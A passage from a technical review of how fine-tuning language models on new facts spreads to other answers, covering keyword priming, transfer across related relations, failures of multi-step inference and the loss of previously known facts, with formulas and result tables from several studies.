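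Attention may be part of the cause. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025) reports that GPT-J edited with ROME wrongly gave the edited answer in over half of test cases when the prompt mentioned the edited subject. In the same study, correcting a drift in the model's attention reduced these failures.

Most of this work used models that are small and old by current standards. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, trained newer models of 2 to 31 billion parameters on false facts, such as Lyon being the capital of France. When another entity's name closely resembled that of the entity whose fact was changed, 64 percent of the correct answers about it became wrong, compared with about 35 percent for dissimilar names. But very similar names made up less than 1 percent of the cases, and among the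 facts surrounding any one changed fact, similarity hardly predicted which would go wrong. The study measured only whether an answer became wrong, not how often "Lyon" was the replacement.

### How a single text primes a word

Ordinary training on running text can also make a word appear in unrelated answers. In *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024) trained PaLM, an older Google model, on five absurd stories while fine-tuning it on other data. One story said that mammals came from Uranus 79 million years ago. Afterwards the model used the number 79 for the running speed of mammals, the distance they travelled and their DNA content. The researchers call this priming. It was much weaker when the model was trained on sensible sentences with the same keywords, or on the absurd stories with their words scrambled. The model also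 retained the absurd stories longest, for more than 10,000 further updates.

To find out which texts do this, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, built a much larger set. They chose twelve keywords, three each for colours, places, jobs and foods, and had a Gemini model write 110 texts for each, or 1,320 in total. The texts range from plain facts to falsehoods and scrambled words. They tested each text in a separate run, including it in 20 to 40 consecutive batches of eight examples while the model trained on unrelated instructions or Wikipedia articles. They used PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models.

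They score the effect with two ratios:

memorization = P_after(keyword | its own text) / P_before(keyword | its own text)

priming = average over test prefixes T of P_after(keyword | T) / P_before(keyword | T)

The test prefixes share the keyword's theme but have no logical link to the text. For example, one text about hurricanes ended by connecting joy with the colour vermilion. After learning this text, the model also connected vermilion with sand, human skin and polluted water. It completed a sentence about polluted water by writing that the colour is often a muddy brown "but it can also be vermilion".

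A high priming score doesn't always mean that the answer changes. If the probability of "vermilion" after a prefix about sand rises from 0.00001 to 0.001, the score for that prefix is 100, but the model will still almost never write the word. Sun and colleagues therefore had the model write continuations, counted how often the keyword appeared, and found that the count rose with the score.

The probability the model gave to the keyword at its place in the text predicted priming better than the other seven properties of the text measured before training. Learning a text caused priming when this probability was below about one in a thousand, but very little when it was higher. The pattern held for all twelve keywords and all three model families. The rarity of the keywords can't explain it, because all 110 texts for a keyword share the same test prefixes and therefore the same starting probabilities.

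When the researchers showed PaLM 2 a text only once every 20 batches, the link between surprise and priming was already clear after three presentations, or three out of some 480 training examples. Two texts with different themes, learned together, each caused as much priming as when learned alone. The link between surprise and priming was much weaker when the researchers put a text into the prompt instead of training on it.

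Priming is also weaker on unrelated topics. After a model was trained on a text about vermilion, the word was much less common in its answers about countries or jobs than in its answers about colours, although its probability still rose somewhat there.

Priming differs from convergence on frequent answers. It makes one rare word more probable, mostly where a word of its kind could fit. If the model ignored the question and guessed according to how often each answer appeared in training, a word in three of 480 examples would remain rare, and it would be no more likely after a question about sand than after one about a job.

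When Pletenev and colleagues trained a model on a single new fact, the variety of its answers barely changed, even though it had never given the trained answer before. This doesn't necessarily contradict the previous point, because they counted only the model's most probable answers. A trained answer can become a hundred times more probable on thousands of questions without becoming the most probable answer to any of them.

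### Why surprising words might spread further

One explanation is that a model has to change more to learn a surprising word. Suppose we count a text as learned once the model gives its keyword a probability of 0.5. If the keyword started at 0.1, its logit has to rise by 2.2 relative to the other words. From 0.001 it has to rise by 6.9, and from 0.00001 by 11.5. If half of this rise carries over to a test prefix, as it would at an overlap of 0.5, the keyword's odds there increase 3-fold, 32-fold and 316-fold respectively.

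Sun and colleagues tested whether memorization and priming rise together over the first five training steps. They did in PaLM 2 but not in Llama or Gemma, and the researchers write that they don't yet understand the mechanism. The calculation also predicts a steady increase in priming rather than a threshold near 0.001. It doesn't explain why the scrambled stories in the 2024 study primed so little, since their keywords should have been at least as hard to predict.

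A study on a different subject offers a more detailed possible explanation. In *A balloon effect*, Kim and Choi (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B to name a particular animal as their favourite. Training raised the probability of the first piece of the animal's name in contexts unrelated to the training data. The probability rose about 8,000-fold in a question about a feared animal, 130-fold inside a list of numbers and 15-fold after "The capital of France is".

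Kim and Choi trace this to the late feed-forward layers, which they describe as a memory with keys and values. Training shifted the outputs of these layers towards the animal's name, in proportion to how active each neuron was on the training prompt. Any other text activates the same neurons to some extent, so the name becomes more probable everywhere, and most of all where the context resembles the training prompt. Before training, they measured this resemblance for 29 new contexts. It closely predicted the order of the increases, with rank correlations of 0.92 and 0.94.

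The models had stored something closer to a word than to a statement. Even when a model was trained to dislike an animal, the probability of the animal's name rose by about the same amount in contexts of liking and disliking. This would explain why "vermilion" appears in sentences about sand when the training text was about joy, and why it appears less often, but still appears, outside the topic of colour. But Kim and Choi trained on many examples that all had the same answer, and they didn't test whether a surprising word spreads further than an expected one.

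### Two ways to reduce priming

If a keyword's low probability causes priming, then making the word easier to predict should reduce priming, even if the content of the text stays the same. Sun and colleagues tested this with what they call a stepping-stone rewrite. One of their texts claimed that the primary colour of a ripe banana is vermilion. The rewrite mentions the usual yellow, then a bright red-orange, and then vermilion, which spreads the surprise over several words.

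The researchers rewrote 48 texts, the four that had primed most strongly for each keyword. The median priming score fell by 75 percent in PaLM 2 and by 50 percent in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original statement. Part of the fall may be due to selection, because texts picked for their extreme scores would probably score lower in any repeat. But simply rewording the texts or adding consequences of the claim reduced priming less in PaLM 2, so the intermediate words seem to matter.

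The other remedy leaves the text alone and changes the update. After 20 training steps, the researchers compared each weight with its old value, undid the largest 8 percent of the changes and kept the rest:

new weight = old weight + change × m, where m is 0 for the largest changes and 1 for all others

In PaLM 2, this lowered the median priming score by 96 percent. Memorization stayed largely intact, and the model predicted Wikipedia text as well as before. Results were similar for Gemma and Llama. A 96 percent reduction would take a score of 100 down to 4, so the keyword would still be four times as probable as before training.

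This is odd because keeping only the largest 15 percent of the changes preserved both memorization and priming. The model can evidently recall the text using either the largest changes or the others, but most of the priming depends on the largest. Sun and colleagues found this by accident and can't explain it.

The right amount to discard may also be hard to find. Undoing the largest 4 percent of the changes reduced priming only mildly. In the 2024 study, Sun and colleagues removed the largest 20 percent of the changes that came from a fabricated story, and the model could no longer recall the story. That study used a different model and different texts, so the two figures don't give an exact range.

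In the 2024 study, the researchers' remedy was the reverse. They kept only the largest 15 percent of all weight changes every 500 steps. This nearly erased the fabricated story and left the main fine-tuning task largely unaffected. The two results are compatible because the researchers were sorting different sets of changes. In the 2024 runs, one story appeared among hundreds of ordinary batches, so most of the largest changes probably came from the ordinary data. The method is useful against false statements that someone has slipped into the training data, but not for adding a fact the model should keep.

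### Trained answers among the changed labels

In their attribution table, Pletenev and colleagues report that target-based changes, which end on a trained answer, make up a larger share of moves up than of moves down (24 versus 4 percent at ten facts). They take this as a sign of more benefit than harm, but much of the difference comes from how they count.

A fact moves up only if the model answers it correctly. Suppose that training makes a model answer "London" to 1,000 questions it couldn't answer before, and that London is right for 20 of them. The counts will include 20 moves up, all target-based. The other 980 answers are wrong, but those facts were already Unknown, so their labels stay the same. Most of the test set is Unknown, and on those facts the counts include a misplaced trained answer only when it happens to be right.

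For the same reason, a trained answer can produce a move up on another question only if it is correct for both questions, as London is for Aldersgate and General Motors Diesel. A word like "vermilion" could spread to hundreds of questions without causing a move up. Any wrong answer can produce a move down, so trained answers are only one source of error among many. Their share of the moves down therefore stays low even when they are numerous.

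The trained questions are still in the test set, so they can also add to the target-based moves up. The next table gives the shares as approximate counts, along with the most trained questions that could be among the moves up.

| New facts | Moves up with a trained answer | Of these, trained questions (at most) | Moves down with a trained answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27 | 10 | 16 |
| 50 | 96 | 50 | 59 |
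| 100 | 67 | 67 | 35 |
| 500, plus 500 known | 591 | 495 | 184 |

At ten facts, at least 17 moves up came from questions the model hadn't trained on, about as many as the 16 moves down. Without any of the trained questions, the larger runs would have fewer moves up than down: 46 against 59, none against 35, and 96 against 184. The true differences are probably smaller. With 100 new facts, the model learned 98, but only 67 moves up had a trained answer, so at least 31 learned facts don't appear as moves from Unknown to HighlyKnown, perhaps because the model missed the answer under one of the ten prompts. The other runs may have similar gaps, but without a separate count for the trained questions, the shares can't show that trained answers help more than they harm.

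Trained answers account for few of the complete losses after training on ten facts, about 16 of 409. Even when an answer matches a trained one, we can't tell from the match alone why the model gave it. If the model newly answers "London" correctly, the cause may be a general rise in the probability of that word, or something the model has learned about the relation in the question.

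## Transfer to questions with a related relation

What a model can learn about a relation depends on how the trained and untrained questions are connected. They may have the same relation, such as when both ask where someone was born. Or they may share only the type of their subjects or answers, which DBpedia records as a relation's domain and range. For example, the question about Aldersgate's borough has a place as its subject, while the one about General Motors Diesel has a company, but both answers are places. Their relations therefore have different domains but the same range. The closest connection is an implication. For example, someone who lives in Paris probably speaks French.

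Learning one answer gives a model information about another only when the first implies something about the second. A model that learns who governs Paris learns nothing about the population of Lyon, although both relations have a populated place as their subject. Training on one question can still change the answer to another that shares its relation or type, because the model may learn what kind of answer to give, or a rule that covers many subjects. We can't tell whether this happened from the proportions that Pletenev and colleagues report for shared domains, since chance could produce most of them. Other researchers have therefore chosen the relations on purpose.

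### Teaching a model an arbitrary rule

Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, built new rules by relabelling facts that models already had. For the relation between places and continents, they assigned each continent a random animal, such as crab for Europe and zebra for Asia. They then taught a model the animals for Paris and other places without mentioning continents, and tested whether it would also pair Munich with the crab. The prompts described an invented novel in which places have animal emblems, so the model wasn't learning anything false about the world.

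The researchers did the same with 70 relations, including the headquarters of companies, and 11 open models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. They trained all the weights of each model on one relation at a time, with at least four training subjects for every answer. Each fact appeared 80 times in four wordings, and every model learned its training facts perfectly. The researchers tested the models with a fifth wording and counted an answer as correct if the model scored the right animal higher than the other animals in that relation.

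Some relations transferred to new subjects much better than others, and the researchers suspected that this depended on how linearly readable the original relation was. A relation is linearly readable if weighted sums of the entries in the subject's internal vector are enough to find the answer. For example, each continent would have its own list of weights and a constant to add to the weighted sum, and Europe should get the highest score for Munich's vector. Geometrically, flat boundaries separate the vectors of European places from those of Asian and African ones. A model can also recall continents when the relation is not linearly readable, for instance if later layers look up each place separately.

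To measure it, Mehri and Schütze took the vector at the subject's last token before any fine-tuning. They reduced it to the 16 directions in which the subjects varied most, rescaled these to equal variance, and fitted a simple classifier, or probe, to the resulting vector z:

predicted probabilities = softmax(Wz + b)

They scored the probe only on subjects it hadn't been fitted on, and subtracted the accuracy of always choosing the most common answer. They also measured recall, or how often the original model picked the right answer for the original relation. The table shows how well each measure predicted accuracy on new subjects across the 70 relations, with ranges covering the 11 models.

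| Predictor | Held constant | Correlation with transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear readability | nothing | 0.87 to 0.92 |
| Linear readability | recall | 0.79 to 0.86 |
| Linear readability | recall, number of answers, number of training subjects, frequency of subjects | 0.70 to 0.82 |
| Recall | nothing | 0.63 to 0.74 |
| Recall | linear readability | 0.40 to 0.58 |

The animals themselves made little difference. With words from 13 other categories, the correlation in a 2-billion-parameter model stayed between 0.91 and 0.93.

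The correlation is high partly because the probe and the fine-tuned model have similar tasks. The probe learns answers for some subjects and predicts them for others from the model's vectors, and the fine-tuned model has to do the same with animals in place of continents. The result therefore suggests that fine-tuning generalizes much as a linear classifier on the original vectors would. If the model had instead first recalled each place's continent and then attached an animal to it, recall should have been the better predictor. The evidence is only a correlation, because the researchers compared existing relations without changing how linear any of them was.

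The formula for a single training step suggests why transfer is linked to how easily a relation can be read linearly. Suppose the model is trained to answer crab for Paris and zebra for Tokyo, and the key for Munich overlaps with the key for Paris by 0.8 and with the key for Tokyo by 0.3. The model gives crab and zebra a probability of 0.5 each on both training questions, and the learning rate is 1. In a step on both examples, Paris raises the logit of crab on Munich by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, and Tokyo lowers it by 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The logit of crab therefore rises by 0.25, and the logit of zebra falls by the same amount. If both overlaps were 0.5, the two effects would cancel out and neither logit would change on Munich. A relation is easy to read linearly when subjects with the same answer share something in their vectors that other subjects lack, which also makes the overlaps unequal.

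The models' errors also matched the probe's answers more often than chance would predict. A model that answers "zebra" for Munich has in effect placed Munich in Asia. Mehri and Schütze translated 37,571 wrong answers back in this way and compared them with several possible explanations, dividing the credit when more than one fitted. The probe's three highest-ranked answers accounted for 21.5 percent of the errors. When the researchers shuffled each model's wrong answers among its own errors, that share fell to 8.8 percent, roughly the level expected by chance. The original model's three highest-ranked answers accounted for 11.5 percent, compared with 7.3 percent after shuffling.

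### One association, right and wrong answers

The researchers designed the crab rule to be correct for every European place, but with real facts, a model can apply a pattern to subjects it doesn't fit. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalization or Hallucination?* that correct and false transfer have the same cause, which they call out-of-context reasoning. This means that the model draws a conclusion from facts it was trained on rather than from the prompt.

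The researchers invented 100 people in five groups of 20. Everyone in a group lived in the same city and spoke the same language. The model learned the city of all 100 people but the language of only four in each group, and the researchers then asked it for the languages of the other 16 in each group. One version used realistic pairs, such as Paris and French. Another matched each city with the wrong language. Three others paired unrelated attributes, such as country of birth and programming language.

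The table gives the average rank of the expected answer among ten candidates, where 0 is the top. The candidates are the five possible answers for each of the two relations, for example five cities and five languages.

| Model | City and real language | City and wrong language | Country and programming language | Profession and colour | Sport and music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
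| OLMo-7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

A model that had learned only to name a language, and picked one of the five at random, would get an average rank of 2. Of the 20 results for arbitrary pairs, 17 are below 2, but only ten are below 1. These results are also best cases, because the researchers tried six learning rates for each combination and reported the one with the lowest rank on the test. False associations therefore transfer, but less reliably than true ones. Huang and colleagues think this is because the true ones agree with what the model learned in pre-training.

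The effect also appeared with real people. When the researchers paired ten birthplaces with ten sports at random, the expected sport had an average rank of 0.7 to 3.3, compared with 4.5 for a random guess among the ten. But the result for Llama varied widely between runs.

Huang and colleagues trace the tendency to the way gradient descent chooses among solutions that fit the training data equally well. In a small example, Alice lives in Paris and speaks French, and Raul lives in Paris. The weights that link the people to the answers form a matrix:

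| | Paris | French |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 1 |
| Raul | 1 | x |

No training example mentions Raul's language, so x can take any value. When such a matrix is trained directly, gradient descent favours a small sum of squared entries. Here the sum is 3 + x², so x ends up at 0 and the model learns nothing about Raul's language. But the attention layers of a transformer multiply two separately trained matrices, and gradient descent then favours a product with a small nuclear norm. The nuclear norm is the sum of the product's singular values, and it is small when the rows repeat one another. It is 2.24 at x = 0 and reaches its minimum, 2, at x = 1, where Raul's row matches Alice's and the model therefore gives French as his language.

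For a simplified transformer with one layer and fixed attention, the researchers prove that the logit of the expected answer exceeds that of every other answer by at least

min(√(m_train / m_test), 1)

Here m_train is the number of people in a group whose language the model was shown, and m_test is the number whose language it has to infer. When m_train is 4 and m_test is 16, the margin is at least 0.5, compared with at least 1 for trained facts. One complete example is enough to make the margin positive, whether or not the two relations have any real connection. In an experiment with small models of this kind, the version with two matrices inferred the missing answers. The version with one combined matrix fitted the training data just as well but inferred none of them. The proof doesn't cover models with many layers.

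The same association can therefore improve the answer for one subject and worsen it for another. Suppose fine-tuning adds 2 to the logit of French for anyone who lives in Paris, and the model must choose a person's native language from five options. The model has no other information about Raul, so all five logits start at 0. The probability of French rises from 0.20 to 0.65, which is an improvement if Raul grew up in Paris. The model has also learned that a little-known Japanese chef now lives in Paris. Before fine-tuning, his logit for Japanese was 1.5 and the other four were 0, which gave Japanese a probability of 0.53. Afterwards, French has a probability of 0.50 and Japanese 0.30, so the model's top answer changes from Japanese to French, which is wrong. For a famous Japanese chef in Paris whose logit for Japanese is 4, the top answer is still Japanese after fine-tuning, with a probability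 of 0.84.

### How a model uses a new fact in a longer chain

A model needs more than an association between two relations when it has to combine a new fact with one it already had. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, taught a model that John Doe lives in Tokyo and then asked which language people in his city speak. They divide the parts of the model that produce the answer into three groups:

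- *Informative components* store the new fact as changes to their weights.
- *Upstream components* process the prompt so that the name retrieves the stored fact.
- *Downstream components* turn the retrieved fact into the answer, in this case Tokyo into Japanese.

The researchers call these components, together, extractive structures. To find the informative components in OLMo-7B, they estimated how much the answer would improve if one component of the original model were given its fine-tuned weights. For the question about John Doe, the most important changes were in the early and middle feed-forward layers, at the tokens of the name.

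Other questions require the new fact as the second step in the chain. For example, after learning that the mayor of Tokyo is John Doe, the model has to name the mayor of the city that contains the Sensoji temple. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned the model with different layers frozen and compared the average rank of the right answer for both kinds of question, where 0 is the best rank.

| Layers frozen | New fact comes first | New fact comes second |
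|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All (no training) | 9.25 | 9.50 |

The model learned the facts perfectly whichever layers the researchers trained, so a test on the trained questions would have shown no difference between the choices of layers. A model works through its layers in order, and a fact stored only in the last layers is retrieved too late to serve as the first step in a chain. The researchers focused on the learning rates at which transfer was most reliable, because it often failed at others.

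Feng and colleagues propose that a model acquires these structures when it is trained on a conclusion after it has already learned the fact that implies it. They tested this with two invented relations, "dax" and "wug". Each city was paired with an animal, so that "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger". Models trained on the facts first, or on facts and conclusions mixed together, could later draw such conclusions about new people. Models trained on all the conclusions first were much worse at this, even though they had learned the same sentences.

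The researchers also moved the rule from one model to another. They took the weight changes from the stage in which a model learned the conclusions and added them to a model that had learned different cities for the same people. The average rank of the right animal for the new cities improved from 9.13 to 1.13. When they instead added the changes from a model trained on the conclusions alone, the rank improved only to 8.38. A fine-tuning set of isolated facts contains no conclusions, so the model has to rely on rules it learned earlier.

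### Conclusions that models fail to draw

Transfer can fail even when the trained fact logically implies the answer. In 2023, researchers reported that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" didn't learn "B is A", and called this the reversal curse. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) shows the same asymmetry by estimating how much a training sentence would affect a particular completion. In a test with an invented substance, rewording the training sentence preserved its influence as long as the subject still came before the answer. A similar test used a sentence about Zorald Pfaff, the first president of the invented Republic of Astrobia. When the order was reversed, this sentence kept some influence, but deleting the words about the presidency didn't change that influence, so it came from the name alone.

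The formula for a single step predicts this. A training step on the question about Astrobia's president raises the logit of Pfaff for similar questions, but nothing in that step raises the logit of Astrobia when the question names Pfaff.

Changes to existing facts also often fail to carry over to related questions. If a person becomes a citizen of Japan, the answer to "Who is the head of state of this person's country?" should change too. Researchers who study editing call such consequences ripple effects. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 213 such questions, without letting the models write out their reasoning. After fine-tuning, the models could state at least 97 percent of the new facts, but they correctly answered only 30 percent of the questions that depended on those facts. With the original facts, they had correctly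 answered 51 to 54 percent of the equivalent questions. In many of the errors, the model named the new country instead of its head of state.

According to Shi, the fine-tuned model learns to output "Japan" but doesn't represent the person's country as Japan where the second step needs it. The second step starts to use the country in the middle layers, so Shi compared the vector there with the original model's vectors for the old and new countries. In Qwen2.5-7B, at the layer where the second step finishes using the country, the vector was closer to the new country in 23 percent of questions before fine-tuning and in only 38 percent afterwards. When Shi replaced it with the original model's vector for the new country, accuracy on a fill-in version of the questions rose from between 21 and 28 percent to about 55 percent, so the knowledge needed for the second step was evidently still in the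 model.

Competition from an old answer can't be the whole problem. Shi also tested the models on invented people, who had no earlier facts. For example, a person was said to work at a real bridge, and the question asked for the bridge's city. After ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B got 11 percent right and Llama-3-8B 17 percent, compared with about two thirds when the question named the bridge. The ranks that Feng and colleagues report look much better, but they only measure where the right answer stood in a list of options, and a model can rank an answer above its alternatives without ever writing it.

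Models do worse still when both facts in the chain are new. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) forced the first fact into earlier layers than the second, and the model still couldn't combine them, so the right layer order seems necessary but not sufficient. Larger models don't solve the problem quickly either. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), transformers with fewer than 8 billion parameters stayed close to random guessing on a simple two-step question about birth years, and the ability barely emerged at 8 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens. These results apply when the model answers directly. If it first writes down the intermediate person or country, it has two ordinary one-step questions to answer.

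### What paraphrases and worked inferences change

Varied wording helps a model retrieve a fact. In an earlier paper from that series, *Physics of Language Models* (2023), models memorized biographies of invented people almost perfectly. The researchers then fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people, but the models correctly answered almost none of the questions about the other half. They did better when the original training included varied versions of the biographies. O'Neill and colleagues likewise found that varied examples reduced the gap between reciting a fact and using it.

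But paraphrases don't seem to be enough for a two-step question. The 30 percent in Shi's experiment came from training on each new fact together with six paraphrases. Adding worked inferences written by another language model gave about the same result, 27 to 34 percent. The worked inferences improved a broader test score, but only on questions whose answers already appeared in the training text. When the model wrote its own practice questions, accuracy rose to between 34 and 38 percent. Varied examples may have helped more in O'Neill and colleagues' study because most of their questions named the subject, whereas Shi's questions require the model to identify an unnamed country first.

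A language model can be trained directly to answer multi-step questions. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) reports that the small GPT-2 model learned to do this from examples, but on the larger of two tasks it needed ten times the training data for three steps and a hundred times for four.

Shi's own remedy changes what the model learns about the fact. It adds a term to the training loss:

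‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

For the Japanese citizen, h is the fine-tuned model's vector at the end of a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of" followed by the person's name. The target e is the original model's vector for "Japan" in the sentence "This is about Japan". A second term keeps the vectors for three other people unchanged. With this method, the three models answered 62 to 71 percent of the two-step questions, more than they did with their original facts.

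The second term addresses unwanted transfer to questions with the same relation. After ordinary fine-tuning on a single fact, the models still correctly answered 26 to 42 percent of previously known questions about other subjects with the same relation, and 65 to 83 percent of previously known unrelated questions. With Shi's method, the figures were 46 to 66 percent and 79 to 92 percent. This comparison includes unrelated facts, so it gives much better evidence that a shared relation matters than the shares for domains do. However, the training was intensive, with 40 passes over each fact and its paraphrases.

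### Where newly correct answers come from

Pletenev and colleagues regard positive shifts on untrained questions as a sign that knowledge may transfer from the training examples. A newly correct answer could be a conclusion from a trained fact, an informed guess, or an answer the model already had but didn't give.

Inference from the trained facts can explain few of these shifts. After the model was trained on ten facts, 111 questions moved from Unknown to HighlyKnown. The researchers had drawn the ten facts at random, and a fact about who plays in a band, for example, implies the answers to very few other questions in the set. Even when a fact does imply another answer, models often fail to infer it.

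The model is also unlikely to have learned a new rule in the small runs. Mehri and Schütze used at least four training subjects for each answer, and Huang and colleagues used four complete examples per group. The DBpedia test set has 390 relations, so 500 random facts average 1.3 per relation, and ten facts will rarely include two with the same relation. At 3,000 facts the average is almost eight, which might be enough for some rules, but the analysis of causes stops at 500 facts. Pletenev and colleagues leave adding training examples that share a relation's domain or range to future work.

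A model can make an informed guess without learning any new rule. If it stops refusing to answer and the subject has a Portuguese name, it may guess Portugal as the country of birth under all ten prompts. The fact would then move to HighlyKnown even though the model has no record of that person. Ghosal and colleagues make a similar distinction between answers from memory and general shortcuts that produce a plausible answer.

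The model had probably already stored some of the answers. *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) proves, for a small transformer, that fine-tuning can make stored facts available even when the fine-tuning examples don't include them. If the examples cover too few of the ways in which pre-training expressed the relations, the facts can stay inaccessible. Ten examples can't cover much of 390 relations, but they can remove refusals and teach a short answer format, which also helps the model give answers it has stored. The 111 questions are only 0.8 percent of those labelled Unknown.

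To tell these cases apart, researchers could sample the model many times before fine-tuning and check whether the right answer already appears. They could also test subjects for which the obvious guess is wrong, such as someone with a Portuguese name who was born in Canada. Finally, they could repeat the fine-tuning with false answers of the same type. Answers the model infers from the trained facts should then change accordingly, while answers it already had should still appear.

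## Why learning new facts damages facts the model knew

When Pletenev and colleagues trained Llama on new facts alone, more facts moved to a worse label than to a better one at every training size. Over-produced answers, trained answers and shared domains could explain only about half of the complete losses after training on ten facts, and some of those matches are probably coincidences. A different explanation is needed for the other half, and for why a model can lose an answer it used to give under every prompt.

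### New facts are learned late

Gekhman and colleagues, who introduced the knowledge labels, tested in 2024 whether new facts cause such losses. They fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 on sets of about 6,000 questions, varying only the share labeled Unknown. They stopped some runs when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data. They continued others for 50 passes, by which time the model reproduced every training answer.

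The model learned the Unknown examples much more slowly than the others. When its accuracy peaked, it had learned most of the known examples but few of the Unknown ones, and removing the Unknown ones from the data barely changed that accuracy. After 50 passes, the Unknown examples clearly lowered accuracy, and the drop was larger when they made up more of the data. The table shows the percentage of test questions answered correctly after training on a single category.

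| Training facts | All test facts, at the peak | All test facts, after 50 passes | HighlyKnown test facts, at the peak | HighlyKnown test facts, after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

Long training on HighlyKnown or MaybeKnown facts did almost no harm. Long training on WeaklyKnown facts made the model lose more than a fifth of its correct answers to HighlyKnown questions, and Unknown facts made it lose over 40 percent. The MaybeKnown facts were the best training data because they improved the model's accuracy on other MaybeKnown questions with little loss on HighlyKnown ones.

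The researchers also fitted a straight line to the accuracies they had measured after each pass:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned / all examples) − 8.3 × (Unknown examples learned / all examples)

Suppose half of the training examples are Unknown. A model that has learned only the known half should score about 40.6 percent, while one that has also learned the Unknown half should score about 36.4 percent. The linear fit accounts for 86 percent of the variation in accuracy. On seven relations that were absent from the training data, the coefficients shrank to 3.2 for known examples and −3.0 for Unknown ones, so learning new facts about where places are located also somewhat reduced accuracy on questions about who founded a company.

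Gekhman and colleagues took this spread to unrelated questions as a sign that the model learns a habit of answering even when it doesn't know the answer. In a preliminary experiment, replacing the answers to Unknown questions with "I don't know" reduced the harm. But they tested only one model, and other explanations also predict some spread between relations.

### Leaving the new facts out

Kaplan and colleagues repeated the experiment on open models. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts about which countries places are in, the capitals of countries, and the languages and countries of origin of creative works. They measured damage on held-out known facts with the same relations.

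In the first one or two passes, the model learned the question format, and its accuracy on the held-out facts reached 93 percent. As it learned the new facts, that accuracy fell to 78 percent, and it stopped falling once the model had learned nearly all of them. A version trained without the new facts finished at 96 percent. Llama-3.1-8B and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 showed the same pattern and finished 11 to 12 points below their versions trained only on known facts.

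Accuracy fell more on facts that the models knew less well. On MaybeKnown facts, it dropped by 21 points in the small model and by 18 to 19 points in the two larger ones. We would expect this from the single-step formula, because the same push overturns an answer more easily when that answer's lead is small.

WeaklyKnown facts are an exception. The small model got about 16 percent of them right before training, about 14 percent after training on the mixture, and 4 to 5 percent after training only on HighlyKnown facts. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that training only on HighlyKnown facts favours the recall of well-stored facts at the expense of faint ones. Such training is therefore safe for other facts the model knows well, but it can damage recall of WeaklyKnown facts.

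### Three explanations and a test with invented names

Kaplan and colleagues compare three explanations for the damage:

- *Cloned answering*: every training example rewards an answer, so the model learns to answer whether or not it has the knowledge. New facts should then do similar damage whatever their subjects are called.
- *Limited capacity*: the weights can hold only so much, and new facts displace old ones. The damage should then depend on how many facts the model adds, and it should be spread widely.
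- *Interference*: an update for a new subject also acts on old subjects with similar internal vectors. The damage should then depend on that similarity.

The earlier test with invented places separates these explanations. Learning a million new facts about name-like places such as Bergadena (from Bergamo and Pasadena) lowered the model's score on facts it already knew by almost 40 points. Using random identifiers such as Loc_fcfb46ee instead lowered it by only 4, although the model learned every new fact in both cases. The damage from name-like places grew steeply between a thousand and a million facts, while the drop with identifiers never exceeded 4 points.

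The kind of answer in the new facts made little difference to how much the model forgot. With a million new facts, the researchers also tried replacing the real countries used as answers with invented country names or random labels. Learning facts about places with name-like names still lowered the model's score on facts it already knew by 38 to 41 points, while learning facts about places labeled with identifiers lowered it by 4.

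They then made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two parts of names like Bergadena with pieces of identifiers. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's vectors for each kind of name were to its vectors for real cities.

| Invented names | Mean similarity to real cities | Points lost after 10,000 facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Two parts replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
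| One part replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Recombined parts of real names | 0.71 | 10.3 |

This is good evidence against a habit of guessing that spreads to all questions. It is also good evidence against displacement, because the model has to store the same number of countries for both kinds of name. The model might still learn to guess only about things that look like place names, which would be a milder version of cloned answering. But a habit that spreads in proportion to the similarity of names is hard to tell apart from interference.

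It's less clear what kind of similarity matters. Kaplan and colleagues call the name-like places "semantic", but Bergadena resembles the names of real cities in spelling as well as in apparent meaning. Dang and colleagues varied the wording of the question instead of the name, and found that shared words spread the damage more than shared meaning did.

### From one update to a million

The formula for a single training step already contains interference, since the push on an old answer is proportional to the overlap of two keys. Kaplan and colleagues extend it to many new facts. They split the total effect on an old fact into a systematic push towards the trained answers, which stays limited however many facts there are, and a fluctuating part. The fluctuating part adds up like a random walk, because different new facts push in different directions. Its size depends on the sum of the squared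 overlaps between the old key and the M new keys:

S = ρ(1)² + ρ(2)² + … + ρ(M)²

The probability of losing the old fact is then roughly

g( m / (η × √(S/d)) )

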